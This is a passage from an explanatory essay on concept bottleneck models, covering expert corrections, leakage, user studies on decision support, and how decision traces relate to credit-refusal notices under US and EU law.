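An expert can also edit a learned rule, for instance by making a concept irrelevant to it. Debot and colleagues suggest this as a way to remove biases. But if the expert makes "cloudy" irrelevant in every rule for "stop", the selector can still pick rules based on the clouds in the image. Cloudiness then no longer appears in the displayed reasons but may still affect the decision.

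### True corrections that make the output worse

An accurate correction can still do harm if it fixes only one of two errors. Suppose the rule is "go if green light and no pedestrian", and the encoder has missed both a green light and a pedestrian. If a person corrects only the green light, the model's decision changes to "go" while the pedestrian is still undetected.

| Corrections | Green light | Pedestrian | Output |
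|---|---|---|---|
| None | False | False | Stop |
| Green light only | True | False | Go |
| Both | True | True | Stop |

The car was stopping by luck. Correcting only the green light sends it towards the pedestrian.

Verghese and colleagues studied how often corrections are harmful in hybrid models, which have unnamed units alongside their concepts. They call a set of corrections harmful if the model's average loss is higher with those corrections than with none. They made 80 lists of 50 concepts from the 312 bird attributes in CUB, trained models on each list, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders.

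Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts increased the loss by 0.0198 on average. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, which penalises wrong outputs when every concept is correct, it reduced the loss by 0.0019. But 91.2% of the correction orders still passed through a harmful state before all the concepts were corrected. Verghese and colleagues added a second training term, which penalises any increase in the loss when one more concept is corrected in a partly corrected example. This reduced the share of orders with a harmful state to 51.4% and the average worst harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004, with almost no change in accuracy.

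The 91.2% figure overstates the problem because it counts any increase in average loss, however small. Experts would also not correct concepts in random order. However, an average can hide large harm to individual cases, and in practice most people will stop partway through the corrections.

Corrections did harm more often when the concept list left out more of what the task needed. In such models, the task predictor learns to combine the unnamed units with the encoder's usual scores, including its mistakes, and a correction changes the scores but not the units. Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, also prove that the two conditions proposed for benign leakage do not prevent harm. Correcting a concept can increase the loss by any amount, even if one condition holds exactly and the other holds arbitrarily closely.

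### Corrections after the images change

Expert help should be most valuable when conditions differ from those in training. A radiologist, for example, can often read a noisy X-ray that confuses a model. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this by adding random specks to test images and then correcting concepts. On a bird task with a quarter of the usual concepts, MixCEM's accuracy before any correction fell from 75% on clean images to 30% when the noise affected 5% of the pixels.

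Concept embedding models gained much less from corrections on noisy images than on clean ones. These models compute two vectors per concept from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects the right one. Both vectors also carry other information from the image, which helps when concepts are missing. Noise distorts this information, so the task predictor receives vectors unlike those it was trained on, even after an expert has corrected every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. An ordinary concept bottleneck model avoids it because a correction sets the concept's score to a fixed value, regardless of the image.

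MixCEM builds each vector from two parts:

vector = fixed part + (1 − H) × part computed from the image

Here H is again the entropy of the concept's score, but in bits. At a score of 0.99, H is 0.08 and the model keeps 92% of the image part. At 0.5, H is 1 and the model keeps none of it. This works because encoders tend to produce less certain scores for noisy images.

On noisy animal photographs, with about a tenth of the 85 concepts available, corrected MixCEMs were up to 48 percentage points more accurate than corrected concept embedding models. The researchers also estimated how accurate a classifier would be if it received only the corrected concepts. MixCEM usually matched or beat this estimate, but the other side-channel designs often fell below it, which means that an expert would have got better predictions in those cases by using the corrected concepts without the image.

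The corrections in these tests came from dataset labels, not from people looking at the noisy images. If the noise also hides a concept from the expert, she cannot correct it, and MixCEM may still let distorted information through.

### When the expert is wrong

Suppose the encoder labels 97 of every 100 concepts correctly and the person checking it labels 95 correctly. If she replaces every score with her own answer, the number of errors rises from three to five. She reduces the number of errors only if she makes changes where she is more likely to be right than the encoder.

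*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) trains models to find those cases. For each concept, and for the output, the model either answers or passes the question to a person. Training rewards the model for passing on questions that the person tends to answer correctly, but penalizes it each time it passes one on.

A test on the CUB bird dataset used a simulated person whose mistakes reflected the original annotators' uncertainty. A model that could hand over both concept and species decisions to this person did about as well as one that could hand over only the species decision. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%.

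Selective questions could still help in individual cases. For a photograph of a sparrow, the model selected five of the 112 concepts for a person to check, including the underparts, which grass partly covered, and the back, which was hardly visible. The person's answers changed its prediction from the wrong species to the right one. One example is weak evidence about the average effect, but it shows how a model could direct an expert to the few concepts worth checking.

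### Repairs that last

Setting the "pedestrian" concept to 1 corrects the error for one child but does not change the encoder, which may also miss the next child at dusk. A lasting fix has to change the model, for example by deleting a wrong prototype.

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, proposed training a model on a person's objections to its reasons. In one of their examples, a scene belongs to a class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder, but every large cube in the training images is grey, so a model can learn to rely on the colour grey. A heat map of the important pixels would still look right, because the cube's colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

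Stammer and colleagues' model lists the shape, size, material and colour of each object before it classifies the scene, and estimates how much each attribute influenced the result. A person can respond with an instruction such as "never focus on the color", which can apply to one image, one class or the whole dataset. Further training then penalises the model if the rejected attributes influence its result. They report that this steered models away from misleading attributes on CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-drawn scenes they built for this purpose.

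The model uses a neural network to classify the scene, so the influence of colour is an estimate. Training could lower this estimate without removing the model's dependence on colour. The safest check is to test the model on cubes of other colours.

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, tested whether deleting the concepts an expert objects to is enough. They used Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. Six people reviewed each model's concepts and marked those that seemed irrelevant, such as "beach" and "harbor". The table shows each model's percentage accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately. The first model has concepts described in words, and the second, PIP-Net, has concepts defined by image patches.

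| Treatment | Concepts in words | Image patches |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8 | 71.9 |
| Marked concepts removed | 13.9 | 74.4 |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 33.2 | 72.5 |
| Removed, then CBDebug | 51.9 | 79.4 |

Removal alone hurt the first model, probably because it had few concepts and relied heavily on the background. Ordinary retraining restored the shortcut through other concepts. With "beach", "harbor" and "lake" removed, the model's most important concepts for water birds included "water", and those for land birds included "bamboo".

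CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's method, changes the training data so that the shortcut no longer helps the model predict the species. It uses the rejected concepts to estimate which photographs fit the misleading pattern, and gives those photographs less weight. Suppose that of 100 photographs, 45 show water birds on water, 45 show land birds on land, five show water birds on land, and five show land birds on water. If background and species were unrelated, there would be 25 of each combination, so each photograph of a common combination gets a weight of 25/45 ≈ 0.56 and each photograph of a rare one gets 25/5 = 5. The method also mixes rejected concepts into photographs that fit the pattern, for example by adding bamboo to a photograph of a water bird on water, while keeping the species label.

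The gains were uneven. The 51.9% figure has a standard deviation of 16 points across the six sessions, and both models improved by only about five points on a second dataset. When a language model did the reviewing instead, worst-group accuracy on celebrity faces rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. CBDebug also assumes that a rejected concept is irrelevant to every class, so it cannot handle a background that causes errors for only one species.

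### What a successful correction is evidence for

If correcting a concept changes the output as expected, the output depends on that concept. Some models fail this test. The correction overwrites the encoder's score, so the test covers only the part of the model after the encoder. A task predictor trained independently of the encoder would respond to corrections just as well if the encoder produced random scores.

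The encoder that swaps pedestrians and red lights also passes the test. When the engineer sets "pedestrian" to true, the car stops, as the rule requires, but the next time someone steps onto the road, the encoder will still report a red light. A failed correction can be more informative about grounding. When replacing predicted concept values with the true ones made one of the knee models worse, Koh and colleagues could tell that its concepts did not match the clinical ones well.

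A successful correction also does not rule out other influences on the output. To look for a side channel, the engineer can give two different photographs identical concept values and compare the outputs. Any difference must come from something other than those values. In a similar test, concept embedding models were less accurate on the noisy images than on clean ones, even with every concept corrected.

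This check misses information hidden in the scores, because correcting a score erases it. In the earlier example, the model's "pedestrian" score of 0.4 meant that there was an ambulance and no pedestrian. The engineer sees no pedestrian in the image and sets the score to 0. The output changes from "stop" to "go", as she would expect from the concept's name, and the car no longer stops for the ambulance.

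## Whether people can check the logic and decide better with it

A correction can only help if somebody notices that a concept or rule is wrong. In most experiments on corrections, a computer program found the errors using the correct answers from the dataset. An engineer without those answers has to find the mistake among all the concepts and rules shown, in the time she has. Even if she can follow every step, her decisions may be no better than if she had seen only the model's answer or used no model.

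### Forecasting as a test

*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of interpretability in the spirit of the Turing test. Under this test, a system is interpretable to a user who can interact with it and accurately forecast its outputs, so the result depends on the user as well as the system. In one example, Donald Duck can work out why his car won't start if the tank is empty, but he needs a mechanic to find an oil leak.

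Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, write the test as an equation. Let m be the model, h the user's own reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable to that user if

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

for every input x. On the left, the model computes an output and the user translates it. On the right, the user translates the input first and then works out the output herself. For the driving model, the engineer reads "pedestrian: 1" as "there is a person on the road", concludes that the car will stop, and compares this with what the model did. If the two sides match for some inputs and not for others, the model is partly interpretable to her.

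The translation does not have to be obvious. Donald Duck also owns a thermostat whose manual he has lost. By trial and error, he learns that its display shows lower numbers as the room gets warmer, and he can then use it to predict whether he will be comfortable.

To be certain that a model passes, the user would have to compare the two sides for every possible input. With n yes-or-no variables, there are 2ⁿ cases. The driving model's three concepts give eight cases, which take a minute to check. The 112 concepts used for the bird dataset CUB give about 5 × 10³³. If the inputs are pixels, a black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ versions. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* wrongly puts this above the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10⁵⁰ times larger, but 10³⁰ cases are still too many to check. A solver cannot run this test for the user,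 because it cannot supply her forecasts.

### Checking one step at a time

Both papers reduce the work by splitting the computation into steps. Suppose a driving model combines twelve concepts, three at a time, into four intermediate ones such as "danger ahead", and then computes the output from those four. Checking every combination of the twelve takes 2¹² = 4,096 comparisons, while checking each step separately takes 4 × 2³ + 2⁴ = 48. This works because, once the engineer knows there is danger ahead, it no longer matters whether the cause is a cyclist or a cow.

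A rulebook with a rule selector, as in the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), reduces the work differently, by giving the reader a single rule to deal with for each decision. Barbiero, Marra and colleagues imagine a thermostat with 365 knobs, only one of which works on any given day, and a light that shows which one. The owner deals with one knob at a time, but can predict tomorrow's temperature only if he knows which light will come on. In CMR, a neural network selects the rule, so someone who understands every rule may still be unable to predict the output for a new image.

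The saving also depends on what the concepts mean. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prove that a user needs fewer checks exactly when certain conditions hold. There must be fewer concepts than input features, the concepts must keep the information that the task needs, and the output must depend on nothing else. The translation must also be sound, meaning that the model's term and the user's term refer to the same things. The theorem does not show that a particular model meets these conditions, and incomplete concept lists, leakage and side channels can all break them. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* leaves verification of the image-to-concept step to a separate procedure.

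A model can pass the forecasting test with the wrong concepts. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give the example of a model with Latin concept names that reports "unum" (one) for an image of a zero. If the user's dictionary translates "unum" as "zero", all the forecasts are correct. The researchers accept that this is a reasoning shortcut and that choosing the right dictionary takes additional information. The driving model that swaps pedestrians and red lights passes even without a mistranslation. The ordinary rule is to stop for either one, so an engineer who forecasts "stop" whenever she sees one of them will always be right.

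### How many concepts people can handle

Barbiero, Marra and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can keep about seven items in mind at once. Reading a trace on a screen is easier than holding a list in memory, so experiments with actual explanations are a better guide to how much people can check.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw ten photographs of scenes and had to say which of four possible answers the model had given for each. Three groups ticked the concepts present in each photograph from a list of 8, 16 or 32, while the screen showed a running score for each answer, which a linear formula computed from the ticks. A fourth group saw example images instead.

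| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts that people recognised | Forecasts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. For the three concept groups, the researchers computed the forecasts from the ticks, taking the answer with the highest score. They had chosen only photographs for which perfect ticks would lead to the model's answer, so all the errors came from how participants read the photographs. More than a third of the forecasts were wrong because people missed a bed or a lamp, or saw one that was not there.

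People also spent less time on each concept when there were more of them, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with eight. They recognized the concepts less well, although the forecasts hardly changed. When participants could choose 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts and were told how often each version matched the model, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6% preferred 64.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 concepts is the upper limit, but their data show a steady decline rather than a clear limit. Recognition was already poor with eight concepts, and nobody had to work with more than 32. A radiologist checking an X-ray for ten familiar signs would surely do better than an online worker looking for ten kinds of furniture. Still, a display of all 112 CUB concepts contains several times more than these participants managed well.

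### How much rule complexity people can handle

Understanding the rules is a separate problem from recognising the concepts. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) isolated people's understanding of the rules by giving them the facts and varying only the rules. The rules were about the food preferences and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A rule might recommend certain foods if an alien is "calm, or nodding and sunny". The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble learned ones. They recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 367, excluding most of the rest for failing the practice questions.

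Participants worked out a recommendation from the rules, checked a proposed one, or decided whether changing one fact would alter the verdict, as an engineer does when she asks whether the car would have stopped without the red light. Checking a recommendation took 4 to 16 seconds longer than working one out, perhaps because participants working one out could give any correct answer. Questions about a changed fact took 9 to 21 seconds longer than working out a recommendation, and participants got more of them wrong.

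Each additional line of rules added about one second to the response time. Each additional intermediate concept, such as a named combination of symptoms that other rules then referred to, added about six seconds. None of the changes in complexity significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so harder rules probably slowed them down instead of making them less accurate. The participants had shown during practice that they could do the task, so the result does not apply to people who cannot.

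People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules defined an intermediate concept by name than when a longer rule spelled out the same conditions. This complicates the argument for checking step by step, because splitting the logic into steps shortened each rule but made people look up definitions. The lookups may matter less for a hierarchical driving model, since most people know what "danger ahead" means and need not check its definition every time. But the name helps only if the model's definition agrees with theirs, and people who skip the definition will not find out whether it does.

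### Decisions about emails and sparrows

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 705 participants after exclusions. Neither measured whether people make better decisions. Participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent in the first experiment, and birds as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows in the second. Most people have experience of suspicious emails, but the email task used concepts that are a matter of opinion, such as "time pressure". The sparrows are unfamiliar to most people, but that task used concepts anyone can look for, such as a striped chest.

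Each participant had one of four levels of support: none, the model's answer only, the answer with six concepts shown as detected or not detected, or the same display with concepts that people could switch on and off to see whether the answer changed. Everyone classified ten items without feedback. The researchers selected the items so that the model was right about eight and wrong about two, one from each class. A participant who always agreed with the model would score 80%. The five most accurate people in each group won a £5 bonus.

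| Support | Emails classified correctly | Birds classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| Model alone, for comparison | 80% | 80% |

With emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, and they did not differ significantly from one another. With birds, both kinds of concept display were significantly better than no support, while the bare answer was not. However, neither display was significantly better than the bare answer with birds either, so the results do not show that showing concepts helped more than the answer alone.

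A real benefit may have gone undetected. For birds, the results are consistent with editable concepts slightly lowering the odds of a correct answer compared with the model's answer alone, roughly doubling them, or having any effect in between. The observed gains were small, though, at two points for emails and four for birds, and people using the full display did only about three points better than the model by itself.

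### Items the model got wrong

The main reason to inspect a decision is to catch the model's mistakes, and overall accuracy can hide how often people do so. On emails the model got wrong, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer. The concept group did about as well as people with no support. This is consistent with the idea that seeing only the answer misleads people and that the concepts give them a reason to question it. However, the difference is barely significant (p = 0.047), and the editable display, which showed the same concepts, had no significant advantage.

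The bird results show the opposite pattern. When the model was right, participants were correct 74% of the time without help, 85% with only the model's answer, 90% with fixed concepts and 89% with editable ones. When the model was wrong, participants with editable concepts were correct 60% of the time. The published averages imply about 69% without help, 55% with only the model's answer and 50% with fixed concepts, give or take a few points for rounding. None of the differences for birds the model got wrong is significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the one between no help and fixed concepts comes close (p = 0.058).

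In the bird task, people given concepts did better mainly because they followed the model more often when it was right. This helps when the model is usually right, but it is different from catching the model's errors, and the benefit would shrink or reverse with a worse model.

### Who changes a concept, and which ones

Participants who could edit the concepts were more likely to change wrongly detected ones than correctly detected ones. In the email task, they changed 22% of the wrongly detected concepts and 9% of the correctly detected ones. In the bird task, they changed 33% and 5%. This is clear evidence that people can tell wrong concepts from correct ones to some degree, but the participants still left at least two thirds of the errors in place.

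Among participants who could edit concepts, 31 of 87 in the email task and 30 of 86 in the bird task changed nothing on any of the ten items. The rest changed about a third of the wrong concepts in the email task and about half in the bird task.

Leaving them out also changes the main result for birds. Accuracy with editable concepts rises from 83% to 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone (p = 0.049). The same exclusion doesn't change the conclusions for the email task. Bogani and colleagues infer that concept bottleneck models can outperform an uninterpretable model if people take an active part.

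The comparison is unfair because it removes passive participants from only one group. The group that saw only the answer had no controls, so there is no way to tell which of its members would have ignored them. Based on the overall figures, the 30 people who changed nothing in the bird task scored about 77%. They might have done better if they had used the controls, or they may have been less interested in the task. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains everything, since the same exclusion did not help in the email task. That is reasonable, but effort may help more on an unfamiliar task, where looking carefully can make up for a lack of knowledge.

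They also attribute the improvement mainly to greater resistance to the model's errors, but most of the overall gain came from birds that the model got right. After the exclusion, accuracy rose from 89% to 91% on these birds and from 60% to 65% on birds that the model got wrong. Because there were four times as many birds that the model got right, they contributed 1.6 points to the overall gain, against 1.0 from the rest. The advantage over the bare answer was also significant only for birds that the model got right.

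Participants were right about 88% of the birds for which they changed a concept and 79% of the rest, but there was no such difference for emails. The difference for birds may not be an effect of editing, because participants chose when to intervene and may have done so when they could see the bird's features clearly. To measure the effect of editing, an experimenter would have to choose at random which items people can edit.

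The bird study also lost many more participants than the email study, and the losses were uneven across groups. The analysis excluded 209 of 551 people, mostly for failing an attention check. Of the 196 who failed one, 130 were in the group without support and nine were in the group with editable concepts. The researchers assigned later participants to whichever groups were short of people, but results were similar for the first 400, who were assigned entirely at random. If the checks removed careless people, the group without support ended up with unusually careful members, and the true benefit of support is larger than the measured one.

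### What the participants could see

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept displays help most when the task is hard, the concepts are easy to identify and people interact with them. This is plausible, but their two experiments cannot separate the effects of the first two conditions, because the bird task was less familiar than the email task and also had clearer concepts. An unfamiliar task with vague concepts, or a familiar one with clear concepts, might have given different results.

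The display also gave participants only part of the logic. The model used a linear formula to turn concept scores into an answer. Participants learned which class each concept pointed to, but not the weights, and the boxes showed only whether a concept was detected, not its score. The instructions warned that the same boxes could therefore lead to different answers. Because participants could not recompute the output, the experiments tested whether it helps to see and switch concepts, but did not test whether it helps to check a calculation.

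Some of the concept names were also misleading. The bird model learned its concepts from CUB's labels, but the researchers reworded some of these for participants, and two of the six concepts ended up with names that did not match what the model had learned. "Brown crown" became "crested head", defined as a small tuft of raised feathers, and a label for the colour of the nape (the back of the neck) became "warm-coloured eyebrow". A participant who switched off "crested head" because she saw no crest was in effect marking the bird's crown as not brown. The concept displays might have done better with accurate names.

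The bird formula classified all 59 test images of the two species correctly when the researchers gave it correct concept values, taken from the dataset's own labels. The task is easy with these labels because CUB gives every image of a species the same ones, but the result still means that editing could have achieved much more than the participants' edits did.

### Clinicians and card players

Specialists might benefit more from such a display. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each as either malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and classified 70% of the images correctly. All the clinicians could adjust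 the concepts with sliders, and half also saw maps of the pixels that had influenced each concept.

The clinicians were right 75% of the time without the maps and 82% with them, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small sample (p = 0.09). Those who adjusted concepts were about as accurate as those who didn't, at 78.6% and 78.0%. No group worked without the model or saw only its answer, so we can't tell how much the model helped, or whether the clinicians would have done just as well alone.

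The clinicians' changes to the model's concepts generally maintained or improved the concepts' accuracy, but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. In simulations that use the dataset's labels, accuracy usually rises with each correction. Furby and colleagues suggest that people and the model rely on different concepts. If a clinician corrects the signs that matter to her but the model gives them little weight, the diagnosis stays the same. Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 adjustments changed the diagnosis. The task predictor was a small neural network, so the clinicians could not look up which concepts mattered and had to find out by moving the sliders.

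In a second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack. The concepts described the cards on the table, and the output was the best move. The experiment used two models, one with 98.9% accuracy in tests and one with 81.3%. The results table shows how often players chose the best move under some of the displays.

| Display | With the accurate model | With the less accurate model |
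|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable concepts, player changed none | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Editable concepts, player changed some | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Showing the concepts significantly improved play compared with showing only the move (p = 0.042, one-tailed). Changing the concepts did not significantly improve it, although there was a promising difference among players with the less accurate model. Each group had only about 13 people, and the figures in the table are unstable. For example, players who could have changed concepts but did not saw the same information as the concept-only group, yet they did four to six points worse. Everyone played the first game without the model and chose the best move 74.4% of the time. Practice could account for part of the later improvement.

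With the accurate model, too little trust was a larger problem among these players than the over-trust that Furby and colleagues worry about. A player who always followed the model's original suggestion would have chosen the best move nearly every time, and no group came close to that. Some players may have trusted their own edits too much, changing correct concepts and then following the new, worse suggestion.

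People can make very effective edits when they know more than the model about the concepts. They know their own interests best, for example, but few are experts on the napes of sparrows. Furby and colleagues cite a document recommender by Mysore and colleagues that described each user's interests as a list of concepts. Users who edited their lists improved the accuracy of the recommendations by 20% to 47%.

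Explanations could also be useful for teaching. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) tested concept-based explanations on two game-like tasks. According to Bogani and colleagues, participants played alone, then with explanations, then alone again, and those given explanations improved more. The study measured what people learned from the model rather than how well they decide with its help. Each condition had 15 participants, who could not change any concepts.

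### Confidence and trust

A display can make people feel better informed without improving their decisions, so reported confidence has to be judged separately from accuracy. In the email experiment, none of the displays affected how confident people were in their classifications. In the bird experiment, people with editable concepts were more confident than those without support, with a median of 4 compared with 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. They were also more accurate, so some extra confidence was justified. Seeing the concepts did not make people significantly more confident than seeing only the answer.

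They did not increase trust either. Participants rated eight statements about the system, and overall scores did not differ significantly between displays in either experiment. After excluding the people who changed nothing, Bogani and colleagues found one difference. Those who had edited concepts agreed less that the system could outperform a novice than those who saw only its answer. On a seven-point scale, the medians were 3.5 against 4 for emails and 4 against 5 for birds.

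The statement was true, since the model was right about 80% of the items, while unaided novices were right about 76% of the emails and 73% of the birds. Seeing a model get concepts wrong may lead people to underrate its answers, which can be right even when the concepts are wrong.

An exploratory analysis of the bird data tested for this effect in people's decisions. With fixed concepts, participants seemed less likely to accept a correct answer when more of the concepts shown with it were wrong. Participants with editable concepts showed no sign of this, perhaps because they could correct the concepts and see that the answer stayed the same. The difference between the two groups was just significant (p = 0.042), but neither group's trend was significant on its own, and no bird had more than two wrong concepts.

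Agreement with the model is another common measure of trust. In Furby and colleagues' study, clinicians' diagnoses matched the model's original ones for 66% of the images where they adjusted a concept and 82% of the others. Because the 66% is close to the share of images the model got right, 70%, Furby and colleagues argue that adjusting concepts helped the clinicians trust the model to the right degree. However, a person can agree with a model as often as it is right and still agree in the wrong cases. Clinicians also had more reason to adjust concepts when they already doubted the diagnosis, which alone would lower agreement on those images.

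Ratings of explanations are even less informative. Blackjack players filled out a questionnaire on how well the explanations conveyed causes. Those who saw only the suggested move gave average scores of 0.74 out of 1 with the accurate model and 0.71 with the less accurate one. The groups that saw explanations gave between 0.74 and 0.78, so a designer would have trouble using such ratings to tell whether players had seen an explanation at all.

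### Experts and learned rules

No expert in these experiments read rules that a model had learned. Most participants were laypeople, and the largest study showed them six concepts but not the linear formula. The 12 clinicians had no readable rules either. The rules for the alien recipes and medicines were readable, but the researchers had written them, and no participant could have objected that a rule was medically absurd. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the use for which rule-based models seem best suited, in which a specialist reads the rules before anyone relies on them.

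Experiments in which people remove concepts from a model come closer to testing whether they can check its logic. Furby and colleagues describe one by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, in which the kind of image a model received changed and participants chose which concepts it should stop using. The model then did better than when concepts were removed at random, and nearly as well as when it was retrained. This shows that people can make useful judgments about a whole model as well as about single decisions. However, judging whether "beach" is relevant to a bird is easier than judging a rule with several conditions or noticing that a rule is missing.

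To test expert review, researchers would need a rulebook with known faults, such as conditions they had reversed or exceptions they had deleted. They could then count how many faults the experts found and how many sound rules the experts rejected, and measure how both numbers changed with the length of the rulebook. Length will probably matter, because recognition declined quickly as the list of scene concepts grew. The doctors who questioned the rule about asthma and pneumonia showed that an expert can catch a dangerous rule by reading it, but their detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many other bad rules they read and accepted.

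## Using decision traces to justify medical and credit decisions

A lender in the United States that refuses a loan must be able to tell the applicant why, and a doctor who follows a program's advice remains responsible for the treatment. Both need reasons they can defend to others. A decision trace may supply these reasons, since it lists the concepts and the rule behind a single output. Whether it is enough depends on who wants the reasons and for what purpose.

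### A refused loan

Suppose a teacher applies for an $8,000 loan. The lender's model has three concepts and two rules: "refuse if unstable income and high debt" and "refuse if recent missed payment". A neural network scores "unstable income" from twelve months of bank transactions. The other two concepts come from simple arithmetic and the applicant's credit file.

| Link | Record for this application |
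|---|---|
| Unstable income | Score of 0.62, above the threshold of 0.5, so true |
| High debt | Debt payments of $1,720 a month are 43% of an average monthly income of $4,000, above the limit of 40%, so true |
| Recent missed payment | None in the credit file, so false |
| Rules | The first rule holds, the second does not |
| Output | Refuse |

The teacher has a permanent job, but the school pays her in ten instalments of $4,800, so she receives no salary in July or August. The network probably inferred instability from the two months without pay.

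### The notice she receives

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rules that implement it, Regulation B, require lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, or at least to tell them that they can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explains in its official commentary that a lender must disclose the principal reasons. It sets no fixed number but discourages giving more than four. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes two further points from the rules. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. The notice could therefore be very short:

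> We cannot approve your application for a loan of $8,000. The principal reasons are:
>
> 1. irregular income
> 2. high debt payments in relation to income

The trace makes this notice easy to write. The rule requires both conditions, so both are principal reasons, and no other concept contributed. If the model used a linear formula over a hundred concepts, the lender would need a way to rank them, and different methods could produce different reasons.

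The reasons also have to be true of the model. A CFPB circular, published in the Federal Register in 2024, repeats the requirement that they "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender could easily break this rule here by choosing the similar-sounding reason "temporary or irregular employment" from the CFPB's sample form, since her employment is permanent and the network scored her deposits. A violation would be harder to see if the "unstable income" score leaked, meaning that it also encoded something else, such as where she shops. "Irregular income" would then not fully describe what the lender scored, and nobody could tell from the trace.

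The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, according to its July 2026 examination procedures. According to *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, a summary by the law firm Bradley Arant Boult Cummings, the changes concern three areas other than the duty to give specific reasons, so that duty remains.

### Questions the trace leaves open

The notice gives the teacher something to dispute, but July and August appear in neither the notice nor the trace. To check the score of 0.62, a loan officer has to open the bank statements and decide what "unstable income" means. The network is wrong if it means that the income might stop, but if it means that deposits vary from month to month, the network is right and the lender has chosen a poor concept. Changing the concept to "false" would turn the refusal into an approval, which shows that the concept affected the decision but not which value is correct.

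The rule raises separate questions, and each needs different evidence:

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Is her income unstable? | Her employment contract and payslips |
| Do people who meet the rule's conditions default more often? | Repayment records of similar borrowers |
| Does the rule refuse some groups more often than others? | Decisions on many applicants, with their group membership |
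| Is it fair to refuse people for this reason? | An argument about what lenders owe applicants |

Even repayment records are incomplete, because a lender never observes whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The asthma rule was wrong for a related reason, as earlier treatment decisions had shaped the data.

A decision rule that never mentions sex or race can still refuse one group far more often, which lawyers call disparate impact. According to Bradley Arant Boult Cummings, the 2026 regulation takes the position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise liability for disparate impact. The Act still prohibits deliberate discrimination, and other laws may still cover disparate impact. An applicant who suspects that the income rule most disadvantages women returning from parental leave therefore has a weaker case under the Act than before.

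### The European right to an explanation

European law gives the applicant a right to know more about the method. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union heard the case of a woman who could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because she had failed an automated credit check. The assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The information it gave her showed a very good credit standing, which contradicted the actual decision.

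The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles her to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. This requirement is close to the first premise of inspection, that the displayed logic produced the output. Even a clear account of some other calculation does not meet it. The Court said the company would have to explain any difference between the result of the actual profiling and the one it reported.

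The explanation must also be short and intelligible. The Court of Justice held that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. It also held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is a sufficient explanation. The Court did not adopt the much longer list of disclosures proposed by an expert whom the Austrian court had appointed. The expert had proposed disclosing the woman's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, the ranges of data that receive the same value, and, so that the woman could check the calculation, a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

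A lender could derive part of such an explanation for the teacher from the trace. She would have got the loan if her debt payments had been $1,600 a month or less, at least $120 less than she pays now. The income condition is harder to explain because "if your income had been stable" describes a change in the model's concept, whereas the Court referred to changes in the personal data. To give her a useful answer, the lender would have to run the encoder again on altered transactions, for instance with the same salary spread over twelve months. The judgment does not settle whether lenders must do this.

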